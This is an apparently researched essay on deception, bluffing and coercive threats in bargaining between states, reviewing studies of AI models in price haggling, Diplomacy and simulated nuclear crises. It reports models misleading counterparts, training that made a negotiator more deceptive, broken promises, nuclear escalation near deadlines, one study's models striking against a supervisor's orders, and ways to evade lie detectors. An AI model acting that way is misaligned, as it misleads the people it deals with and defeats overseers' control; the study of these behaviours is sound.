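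Without such a subsidy, the mediator has to turn down some good trades to keep people honest. If the cost and the value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best possible scheme allows a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. It blocks about 44 percent of the worthwhile trades but loses only about 16 percent of the total benefit, because the blocked trades are the ones with the least to gain.

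Later work has found limits to the problem. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that the loss is at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) dropped the usual assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much money they have, and found cases in which every worthwhile trade can happen.

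The theorem also matters less in disputes where everyone knows that some deal beats fighting. When both states know that A has a 60 percent chance of winning, they both do better with a 60 to 40 split than with war, however much damage war would do to B. A mediator could propose that split without asking either state for information. The obstacle is that A expects to gain more by gambling on a higher demand. The theorem matters more when it is unclear whether any deal is worth making, as in an exchange of technology whose value each side knows only for itself. A more intelligent mediator would face the same limit, because both sides would still gain by lying to it.

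### When a bluff pays

Suppose a bluff gains a state *G* if it works and loses it *L* if the other side catches it, which happens with probability *d*. On average the bluff brings in (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*. This is positive when

*d* < *G*/(*G* + *L*)

In an earlier example, B claimed a 55 percent chance of victory when the truth was 40 percent, and stood to gain 15 points if A believed it. Suppose B would lose 30 points if caught, through a harsher demand and lost trust. Bluffing then benefits B on average only if A catches fewer than 15/45, or one third, of its bluffs. B gains an average of 6 points per bluff if A catches one in five, and loses 7.5 if A catches half.

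Fairly small changes in A's chance of catching the bluff can therefore change whether B should bluff. If that chance falls from 40 to 25 percent, B goes from losing an average of 3 points by bluffing to gaining 3.75. A heavier penalty makes bluffing less attractive. If B loses 60 points when caught, it should bluff only when the chance of detection is below 20 percent.

The formula assumes that A believes any bluff it does not catch. If A ignores everything B says, B gains nothing, however well it lies. Bluffs work best when most statements of the same kind are true, or when a state can fake a signal that is usually costly.

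AI can lower *d* by making deception more consistent. Governments that lie often give themselves away when an ambassador says one thing and a ministry publishes another. An AI adviser could check each new statement against everything the government has already said and adapt the same false story to each listener. But AI can raise *d* too, because the rival can run the same check and compare the story with satellite images and shipping records. Nobody has measured which effect is larger between governments.

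### Models that misled and still lost

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested how honest language models are when they bargain. Five models haggled over cheap groceries such as rice and bread, each against a copy of itself. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller each named a price and sent a message at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Each model played 320 games, 80 in each of four conditions: both sides knew the other's limit, only the buyer did, only the seller did, or neither did.

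GPT-5.2 saw both sides' true limits and rated how honest the informed side was about its own, from 0 to 4. A 0 meant an outright lie, a 1 meant a misleading but technically true claim, and a 2 meant keeping quiet about damaging facts. The prompts did not tell the agents to deceive, but the informed side scored close to 1 with every model.

| Model | Informed seller's honesty | Its share of the gains | Informed buyer's honesty | Its share of the gains |
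|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 29% | 1.02 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 28% | 1.01 | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 33% | 1.16 | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 41% | 1.26 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 42% | 1.23 | 35% |

The informed side used its extra information to mislead, yet it got less than half of the gains every time. When both sides knew everything, they split the gains roughly equally. According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, informed agents conceded toward the price the uninformed side had named. One possible reason is that a seller who knows the most a buyer will pay sees no point in asking for more, while a buyer who does not know the seller's cost may open well below it. Their concessions would then meet at a price that favors the buyer. Informed sellers also did worse in Cosentino and colleagues' car sales.

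Some lies did work. In one game, neither side knew the other's limit. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller had bread worth $1.32 to it, and the buyer would pay up to $2.64. When the buyer offered $1.50, the seller replied that this barely covered the flour and the time. It later said it could not go below $2.30, and they traded at that price, which gave the seller about three quarters of the gains from trade.

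This part of the study cannot show whether a misleading model would beat a candid one, because each model played only copies of itself and the two sides nearly always divided everything available between them. The honesty scores also depend on a single judge, which was one of the models tested.

### Training for profit

The study's training experiments provide the clearest evidence that better bargaining and dishonesty go together. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by trial and error, rewarding it only for the share of the gains it won. They compared two training methods and tested the trained models against the original on identical games.

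Buyers trained against an uninformed seller moved the price in their own favor by about 45 percent of the available gains, and their honesty scores fell by about 0.35 points. Sellers trained with one method moved the price in their favor by 35 percent of the gains, and their honesty scores fell by 0.44 points. With the other method, the figures were 47 percent and 0.72 points. The more aggressive seller pushed the average price above what the item was worth to the untrained buyer, who therefore lost money on a typical deal.

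The trained sellers' rate of agreement also fell, by 13 percentage points with the milder method and 28 with the harsher one. When the researchers trained a single model to play both roles against itself, prices mostly moved toward the seller instead of settling at an even split, and fewer games ended in a deal. In one condition, the harsher method reduced the two sides' combined result from 90 to 83 percent of what was available. If two states both trained their AI delegates to win, they could likewise end up with less to divide and less reason to believe each other.

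Training barely changed the agents' language. In one game over a bag of salt, the trained seller said it wanted a fair price that benefited both parties, and asked for $7.00. The salt was worth at most $6.17 to the buyer, who paid $6.50. The judge gave the seller a 0 for honesty, although it had made no specific claim about its costs. Some of the measured fall in honesty may therefore reflect high demands made in polite language, which is a different problem from false statements of fact. A diplomat facing such an agent would still be unable to judge its terms by its friendly tone.

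Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and their agents remembered nothing between games, so they had no reputation to protect. The results show that a developer can get a more deceptive negotiator without asking for one, but not how such a negotiator would treat a partner it expected to meet again.

### Keeping and breaking promises in Diplomacy

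Researchers have studied broken promises mostly through Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Before each turn, the players talk in private and promise one another support or peace. They then reveal their moves at the same time, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises. Players need allies to get ahead, but only one can win outright, so most alliances eventually break down.

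The best-known AI Diplomacy player is Cicero, which Meta entered anonymously in an online league in 2022. It played 40 games, scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 percent of those who had played more than once. A planning program chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was addressing, and a language model then wrote a message that matched the plan. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described these messages as "largely honest and helpful" in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* called Cicero almost entirely honest, but The Washington Post wrote that it was adept at trickery.

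Cicero's design explains how both descriptions could seem right. Its messages reflected what it planned to do when it sent them, but it made a new plan every time it sent or received a message, and it acted on the latest one. It could promise to support France, get a better offer from Germany, and attack France without warning. A filter also blocked messages likely to hurt its position, such as one telling a neighbor about a coming attack. Cicero was mostly honest if honesty means believing what one says at the time, but an ally who relied on an outdated promise could reasonably call it dishonest.

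Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested this in 24 games between Cicero and people who knew an AI was playing. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76 percent of its messages to humans. Humans broke one in 1.2 percent of their messages to Cicero and 1.5 percent of their messages to one another. These figures are rough, since only about half of the broken commitments the researchers' software flagged were real.

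People nevertheless distrusted Cicero more. They marked 14.4 percent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of those from other humans. They were poor judges, since senders had admitted to the researchers that they were lying in only five of the 162 human messages marked as lies. People also lied to Cicero more often, in 273 of about 5,150 messages, compared with 45 of about 2,280 to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest they did so because they believed Cicero would not hold a grudge. States might likewise lie more to another state's AI delegate if it seemed equally forgiving.

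In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) built agents that signed simple contracts about their next moves instead of chatting. When the contracts were binding, agents that could sign them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. An agent that assumed its partner would keep the deal, and chose its own best move accordingly, won two to three times as often as honest agents. The researchers also designed agents to retaliate against partners that broke contracts.

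Agents used one of two defenses against players who broke deals. The milder was to stop making deals with the offender. The stronger was to spend the rest of the game trying to reduce the offender's chance of winning as well as raise their own. When most players punished offenders this way, routine contract breakers won less often than the players who punished them.

Finally, the researchers tuned a contract-breaking agent to do as well as possible against six agents that punish betrayal. It broke a contract only when the immediate gain was large (high *G*) and the others were too weak to retaliate (low *L*). It kept 99.7 to 99.8 percent of its contracts. In one version of the game, it first broke a contract on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It still won 1.0 to 1.7 percent more often than the punishing agents.

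Punishment was so effective partly because every agent could see on the next turn whether its partner had kept the contract. Detection was certain, so only the size of the penalty mattered. Punishing also puts the agents that do it at a disadvantage, and the researchers found that these agents may have reason to stop. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), a plain-language account of the work, suggests that repeated games and reputation systems may be needed to sustain cooperation.

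More recent language models can play the game without special training, and they break many more promises. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) followed four models as each played eight games as France. One copy of GPT-4o found promises in the messages, and another checked them against the next moves. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2 percent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2 percent. These rates are not comparable with Cicero's 0.76 percent, which is a share of all messages, including those that promised nothing.

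The models mostly kept promises that required little of them. They broke 10 to 30 percent of their promises to stay neutral, but 60 to 78 percent of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units. Some of this was probably incompetence, since the judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise and the models often got the game's orders wrong, especially orders to support another unit. Punishment can deter only players that were able to keep their promises, although an ally left without help suffers either way.

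Duffy and colleagues also tested how a player whom everyone else treated as an enemy could win others over in a single round of messages. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, but the only model that received the messages was Mistral-Small, a small model. Messages disguised as official commands could also sway it, a weakness that other AI negotiators share.

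In the board game Diplomacy, a player who breaks a promise risks only losing the game. Models have also signaled one thing and done another in simulated nuclear crises, which the next section describes.

### Catching a lie

Diplomacy has also served as a testing ground for lie detectors. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built one that looks for offers that are too good to be true. It uses the part of Cicero that estimates how well each player will do after a given set of moves. When one player proposes a plan to another, the detector compares what would happen if the players followed the plan with what would happen if they did something else. It asks:

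- How much would the recipient gain by going along, if the proposer kept its word?
- How much would the recipient lose by going along, if the proposer broke its word?
- How much would the proposer gain from the recipient's going along, if the proposer followed its own plan instead?

A small neural network combines the three answers with the wording of the message to decide whether to flag it as a lie. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies, so its precision (the share of flagged messages that were lies) was 0.950. Its recall (the share of lies that it caught) was only 0.238. When people corrected the software's reading of the proposed moves by hand, recall rose to 0.300. On a second set of games, precision fell to 0.727.

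For comparison, the researchers asked a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge the messages directly. It caught 55 percent of the lies but flagged nearly half of all messages, and more than nine in ten of its flags were false alarms.

Under the bluffing condition, with *G* = 15 and *L* = 30, B gains on average from bluffing when the chance of detection is below one third. Against a detector that catches 24 percent of lies, B would gain about 4 points on average, and the penalty would have to rise to 48 to remove that gain. The language model's 55 percent detection rate would deter B less than the figure suggests, because A could not punish B every time the model raised an alarm without mostly punishing honest statements. Deterrence depends on the chance that A detects the lie and trusts the detector enough to act.

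Of the 61 lies that the detector missed, 41 proposed no specific move. Some lies in the game are false excuses or empty declarations of loyalty, which give the software no plan to evaluate. A claim such as "we will fight for this port" would probably be just as hard to check. The detector also depends on a program that models what each player wants and rates every position, and nobody has such a program for real governments.

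Wongkamjan and colleagues warn that research on detecting deception could help future systems hide it. A state with a copy of its rival's detector could rewrite a false message until it passed. Keeping the detector secret would help, as would using evidence that the sender does not control.

### What is different between real states

Governments have much more of that evidence than players in a game do. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Japan insisted on a battle fleet 70 percent as large as the American one. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegates and learned that Japan would settle for 60 percent. The Americans held out, and Japan accepted that figure. Even perfect arguments from Japan's delegates would have made no difference, because the Americans didn't have to rely on what the delegates told them.

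AI gives intelligence services a new target as well as a new tool. The agents in the grocery experiment wrote a short private note on strategy before each message, and the bread seller's notes included its plan to open high and concede slowly. If a foreign ministry prepared a bluff with an AI adviser, the prompts and drafts would record the bluff, and a spy who copied them could discover it without analyzing the ministry's public statements.

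Getting caught also does more harm when two states will meet again. If B expects ten more disputes with A, and would lose 5 points in each because of a reputation for lying, *L* rises from 30 to 80. The bluff is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 16 percent. The effect is weaker for a leader who expects to leave office soon. It is also weaker when the stakes are so high that the present dispute matters more than all the later ones, which is the kind of moment the tuned contract breaker in Diplomacy waited for.

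In a long relationship, even statements that carry no direct penalty can be informative. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) describes a threatened state that can give in or stand firm, but can also find new allies, build weapons or strike first. A hostile statement may therefore provoke a reaction that hurts the state that made it. A state that cared little about an issue would have reason to avoid that risk, so the other side can learn something from a hostile statement. This qualifies the earlier example, where B had nothing to lose by claiming to be resilient.

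Outsiders can check many diplomatic claims. Inspectors can compare a declaration of missile numbers with factory records and visit the sites, and AI could help them find inconsistencies across thousands of pages. AI could also help the inspected state forge those records, although the forgeries would still have to match deliveries, payrolls and photographs that other people hold. Claims about weapons that inspectors are not allowed to see are easier to fake, including a claim to have a launch system that would retaliate automatically. Resolve is even harder to verify, because a government may not know whether it would fight until it has to decide.

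## Making threats, and what AI models do in simulated crises

A state that cannot deceive its rival may still be able to coerce it with threats. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, set out much of the theory of threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). He argued that the power to hurt is most useful in bargaining before a state uses it, because the target will give something up to avoid future harm. A threat therefore needs assurance as well as credibility, since the target must also believe that complying will spare it the harm.

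### When a target gives in

Suppose A threatens B with harm worth *H* unless B makes a concession that would cost it *c*. B sees a chance *r* of suffering the harm if it refuses, and a chance *s* of suffering it even if it complies. B expects to lose *r* × *H* by refusing and *c* + *s* × *H* by complying, so it gives in when

(*r* − *s*) × *H* > *c*

Suppose B would lose 100 if the threatened harm occurred and 30 by conceding. If B sees a 50 percent chance of harm after refusing and a 10 percent chance after complying, complying reduces its expected loss from harm by 40, so B gives in. If the chance of harm after complying is 30 percent, the reduction is only 20 and B resists. The threat is equally credible in both cases, but the assurance that complying will prevent the harm is weaker in the second. Schelling's example was a person with a gun who threatens to shoot if someone takes another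 step, which works only if that person believes that standing still is safe.

| A's threat | Chance of harm if B refuses | Chance of harm if B complies | Harm | Left side | Cost of conceding | B's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good assurance | 50% | 10% | 100 | 40 | 30 | Give in |
| Poor assurance | 50% | 30% | 100 | 20 | 30 | Resist |
| Poor assurance, more credible but more erratic | 70% | 45% | 100 | 25 | 30 | Resist |
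| Poor assurance, heavier but less credible | 40% | 30% | 200 | 20 | 30 | Resist |
| Poor assurance, smaller demand | 50% | 30% | 100 | 20 | 15 | Give in |

Ten points of extra credibility help A exactly as much as ten points of extra assurance, but many steps that raise credibility damage assurance. If A masses troops on B's border, or has a leader known for rash decisions, B will think an attack is more likely if it refuses, but also if it complies.

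B also has to consider whether A will make another demand. If B thinks that conceding would bring a 50 percent chance of a second demand of the same size, the expected loss from conceding rises from 30 to 45, and even the threat with good assurance fails.

Assurance is easier to give in deterrence than in compellence. Under deterrence, every quiet year is evidence that doing nothing is safe, but the target of a compellent threat has no such record. Schelling added that a compellent threat needs a deadline, since the target could otherwise put off complying forever. When the deadline passes, the state that set it has to carry out the threat or lose credibility.

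### What AI could add

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies coercion and extortion as a form of conflict between AI systems, and lists threats and extortion again among the problems of commitment and trust. Hammond and colleagues also point out that agents aligned with different owners can still conflict when the owners' interests diverge. An AI system therefore does not have to malfunction to become a tool of coercion. Their classification does not show how well AI systems can coerce anyone, and the evidence on that varies with the task.

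An AI adviser might look for pressure points, meaning ways for A to hurt B badly with little loss to itself. It could search trade records, court filings and stolen messages for them faster than human analysts could. This use of AI for coercion is still conjecture. One agent in the MIT competition tricked its opponents into disclosing their limits, which showed that a model can extract private information from another model, but the agent could threaten only to walk away.

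AI might also help a state fit its demand to the target. With good assurance in the example, A can demand any concession worth less than 40 to B. If a model estimated B's beliefs well, A would demand 39. If it overestimated B's fear, A might demand 45 and have to carry out the threat or back down when B refused. Models trained to bargain won larger shares in simulated sales, which is some evidence of this skill, although a refused offer in those sales harmed nobody.

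There is less evidence on timing. An AI system could advise A to make its threat just before an election or during a currency crisis. In the simulated crises described below, one model held back for many turns and then escalated sharply just before a deadline. This shows some sensitivity to timing, although the model was responding to a deadline the experimenter had set.

Finally, AI could run many threats at once. Software is easy to copy, as Hammond and colleagues note, so drafting a hundred tailored threats need not take much more effort than drafting one. The same isn't true of carrying them out. Suppose A threatens 20 targets, each has a 10 percent chance of giving in, and each concession is worth 30 to A. A can expect two concessions, worth 60, and must then harm the other 18 targets or lose credibility. If A loses 5 on each punishment, it loses 90 on all 18 and ends up 30 worse off.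 If it loses only 2 on each, it loses 36 and ends up 24 better off. Mass coercion therefore works much better with harms that take little to inflict, such as leaking stolen files, than with military force. This too is conjecture about states, since no experiment here tested it.

A machine that carried out threats automatically could also raise *r*, which the next section considers.

### A nuclear crisis played by three models

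The most detailed evidence on how language models handle threats between states comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a simulation study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Payne based the two invented states, Alpha and Beta, loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads to Beta's 347, while Beta had 140 army divisions to Alpha's 16. The causes of the crisis across the seven scenarios included a test of each state's standing with its allies, a race for mineral deposits, and fear of a surprise attack.

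In each turn, a model first assessed the situation, including how far it could trust its opponent's statements, and then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced what it intended to do (its signal) and chose what it would actually do (its action), which could differ from the signal. Neither side saw the other's signal or action for that turn until both had committed.

The actions came from an escalation ladder, an idea of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who arranged the steps from a diplomatic dispute to all-out nuclear war in order of severity. Payne's ladder had 30 options:

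- eight conciliatory options, from a symbolic concession to complete surrender
- a return of all forces to their positions before the crisis
- eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military options
- nine nuclear options short of all-out war, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to strikes on military targets and threats against cities
- all-out nuclear war

Each option had a score between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. After each turn, the side with the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the gap. A lead of five points won the game outright.

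The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear signaling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95 percent of games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets. In 76 percent, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic attack. The first figure may overstate how many games included actual strikes, because Payne counts every move at or above the tactical level, and two of the higher levels are threats against cities.

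Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but a model chose it in only one. Gemini had been told in that scenario's prompt that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant "total annihilation." The other two wars resulted from random accidents that Payne had included, which had a 5 to 15 percent chance of moving any nuclear-level action up the ladder by one to three rungs. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those games and a set of tactical strikes in the other.

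### Restraint that ended at the deadline

Nine games had no deadline other than a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had known deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, although half of these ended in an outright win well before the deadline. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches against other models, and its median highest move was deploying tactical nuclear weapons nearer the front. In the games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median highest move lay between a threat against cities and a final warning. It reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Claude won all six of its matches without a deadline and two of six with one.

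In one twelve-turn game, Claude was almost four points ahead of GPT-5.2 on turn 11. Claude wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to act on an earlier nuclear threat suggested weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright. In another game, a race for minerals, whoever held more territory on turn 15, the last turn, would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat," launched a limited nuclear strike, and won.

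GPT-5.2's opponents had often noticed the danger. Before one final turn, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's pattern of empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only another threat. A state that used an AI simulator to predict a rival could make the same mistake if most of the rival's record came from calmer times.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the answers they prefer. In his view, this gave the model a high threshold for violence, which looming defeat could overcome. Even then, the model described its strikes as limited to military targets. Payne could not test his explanation because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training.

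For anyone who wants to use such a model in diplomacy, the pattern matters more than its cause. Ultimatums create time pressure, and a ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended exercises would have found it too passive and might have missed how it behaved when time ran out.

### Threats that seldom moved the opponent

Payne concluded that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The models made 285 explicit conditional threats, of the form "if you do this, we will do that." On the next turn, the opponent de-escalated after 77 of them (27 percent) and stayed at the same level or escalated after the other 208. Payne's published total does not separate those last two responses, so it does not show how many threats were followed by escalation.

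Nuclear actions did no better at getting opponents to de-escalate. Opponents did so after 25 percent of all moves at the nuclear level, including signaling. For moves at or above the tactical level, the figure is 18 percent in the main text but 4 out of 28, or 14 percent, in an appendix table.

Credibility explains little of this. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the conditional threats and often failed to back them up. Claude made 34 and followed through much more reliably. Yet opponents backed down after 29 percent of Claude's threats and 27 percent of GPT-5.2's. If threats had failed mainly because opponents didn't believe them, Claude's should have worked much better.

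Poor assurance is a likely reason they did not. When Claude took low-level actions, they matched its signals 84 percent of the time. It did more than it had announced 70 percent of the time at middle levels and 60 percent of the time at the highest levels. An opponent could believe that Claude would strike but have no reason to think that conceding would stop it. Gemini matched its signals only half the time, and it wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait." Such a reputation raises both *r* and *s*, but a threat works only if there is a gap between them.

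The models also passed up a simple way to reassure each other. Accidents affected 18 of the 21 games, and only the side that had one was told that the escalation was unintended. The prompts included an invitation to share this with the opponent, but no model ever did.

The scoring made it harder for either side to assure the other that complying was safe. A side lost territory in the same turn if it stepped down and its rival did not, and neither side could bind itself to stop once the other complied. A threat could also win territory without persuading the opponent, because high-scoring actions gained ground regardless. The models therefore had reason to threaten even when they did not expect the other side to yield.

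This probably also helps to explain why, in about 650 choices, no model in Payne's study ever picked one of the eight conciliatory options, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return its forces to where they had started, which happened 45 times. Payne suggests that training may have taught models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as fatal to their reputation. His prompts encouraged them to see concessions that way. In the alliance scenario, he told them that backing down would set off a cascade of defections to the rival.

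### How much the simulation can show

Payne acknowledges that 21 games is not many. GPT-5.2 also faced different opponents in the two kinds of game. Three of its four open-ended matches were against Claude, the strongest player, while five of its eight deadline matches were against Gemini, the weakest. The difference in opponents does not explain the reversal, because against Claude, GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games and won all three deadline games. If deadlines had no effect, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that its three wins in those six games all came with a deadline. This evidence is suggestive, but the sample is small, and the deadline scenarios also had different stories and stakes.

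Payne also does not report how often opponents stepped down when nobody had threatened them, so we can't tell from the count of failed threats whether threats helped. If opponents stepped down 27 percent of the time after a threat, threats helped if the rate without them was 10 percent, but backfired if it was 40 percent.

His design also left little room for a deal. The minerals went entirely to one side, which removed the range of settlements that both sides would normally prefer to a fight. Because both sides moved at once, neither could make an offer and wait for a reply before acting. Payne chose simultaneous moves to reproduce the uncertainty of a crisis, and leaders do have to guess at each other's intentions. But a real government can often delay an attack for a day to see whether an ultimatum has worked.

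Still, the rules did not fully determine how far the models escalated. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling. Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities in the same scenario. A government's choice of model could therefore affect escalation even if its instructions stay the same.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the accident rule because accidents could only push actions upward and Payne counted the results in the models' totals. He disclosed that both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidental, but elsewhere he described the model as willing to wage all-out war, which its choices do not support. According to the same post, the most aggressive model chose actions at or above the tactical level at most 11 percent of the time. That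 is compatible with 95 percent of games reaching that level, since one such action in a long game is enough.

The newsletter *Trigger-Happy AI?* noted that Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4's successor months before the other two models came out, so the comparison was uneven from the start. All three companies have since released newer models. The percentages in the table are weak evidence of how those newer models would behave, but models still need to be tested under different deadlines.

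### Earlier wargames

Payne's study followed two from 2024 that first drew attention to the problem. In one, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and foreign policy decisions for invented nations. All five escalated, though most actions were peaceful. There were rare outbreaks of extreme violence, including nuclear strikes, and they followed no reliable pattern that an observer could have used to predict them.

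Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with changes to the scenario. The models also failed to reflect meaningful differences between the kinds of people they were asked to play. Payne's study had no human players for comparison, so its results cannot show that models use nuclear weapons more readily than people would in the same game.

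The concern persisted in some newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, including o1 and Claude 3.5. Even with better reasoning, some took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

### What later experiments found

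The closest thing to a replication of Payne's simulation gave a different result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own aims and could describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The game turned nuclear only when Red received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

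This suggests that the goal matters more than the weapons. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they warn that they cannot tell whether their results differed from Payne's because of the goals or the free choice of moves, since their setup differed in both. If the goal is the cause, the risk would lie partly in how officials write instructions, because ministers ordinarily ask advisers for things like "Resolve this on our terms".

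*Age of LLM* (2026) offers a similar warning from a two-player strategy game. Its prompt named nuclear and military victory as the ways to win and mentioned peace only as a way to force a draw, which the paper says probably pushed the models toward fighting. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that human wargames have the same problem, because the result depends on what the designers want to test. For example, a game about restoring peace after nuclear use has to begin with nuclear use.

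A more controlled experiment supports the idea that deadlines are dangerous. Chupilkin (*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, 2026) ran 320 short games with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In each period, a player could attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best result for a player was to attack a peaceful opponent, followed by peace for both, war for both, and being attacked while peaceful.

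| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players, known to last ten periods | 100% |
| Two players, unknown length, with public messages | 42.5% |

Every version could last up to ten periods, so only the players' knowledge of the end point changed between the first and third rows. Game theory predicts the result. In the last period, attacking has no later consequences, so both players will attack. Since they both know this, keeping the peace in the ninth period cannot prevent an attack in the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. Payne's deadlines worked somewhat differently, because they mainly affected players that were about to lose, but in both cases a player could no longer expect to benefit later from holding back.

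Non-binding messages cut the share of wars in Chupilkin's game by about a third. They can help here because both players prefer peace to mutual war, and each needs to hear that the other intends to keep the peace. Players used the messages to propose informal rules and to promise restraint in return for restraint. Such assurances were scarce in Payne's crises.

### Asking a model for advice

Governments are more likely to ask a model for advice than to let it command a nuclear force. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests models in a role closer to that of an adviser. Researchers at the company Scale AI and at CSIS, the think tank behind the Ukraine peace simulator, wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models to recommend an action from a fixed list. They varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to every model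 five times.

In a crisis, each of the eight models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but recommended threatening to use them 8 to 22 percent of the time, depending on the model. One of the eight was GPT-5.2, which reached the tactical level in every one of Payne's deadline games.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both players. If each decision carried a 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found for any model, about 45 percent of games would include at least one use. That is still far below Payne's 95 percent, and the rest of the gap probably reflects his scenarios, his scoring, and the way one side's escalation prompted the other's. Testing a model one question at a time can therefore make it look safer than it would be over a long crisis.

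The advice was also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this inconsistency, and an official could exploit it by asking until the model recommended the threat he wanted, then presenting that as the model's advice.

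The answers also varied by country. Averaged across the models, 31 percent chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the prompt put North Korea in charge, compared with 10 percent for the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in policy. But Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point out that states publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on public statements could therefore overestimate a rival's resolve and might advise its user to give in to threats that the rival would never carry out.

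Panda and Reddie also blame the wider literature, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat or end a war. They argue that we can learn about models from games between them, but not about human leaders. That is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict how a president would behave, but a weaker objection to using them to predict what an AI adviser would recommend to a president.

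*Position* (Matlin, 2026) goes further and argues that no wargame run with language models should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. One concern is that when a model acts as referee, it decides what each move achieves as well as what the players attempt, and its rulings can escalate the crisis. Payne avoided this by using fixed rules to calculate the results. That is harder in free-form games, where somebody has to judge moves the designers did not foresee.

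Limiting models to a fixed list of options can also exclude the answer they would otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options on a sample of prompts, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. A model that can only choose between cooperating and refusing cannot suggest that each side act once the other has. Coercion needs the same kind of conditional offer, because the target has to know what it will get for complying.

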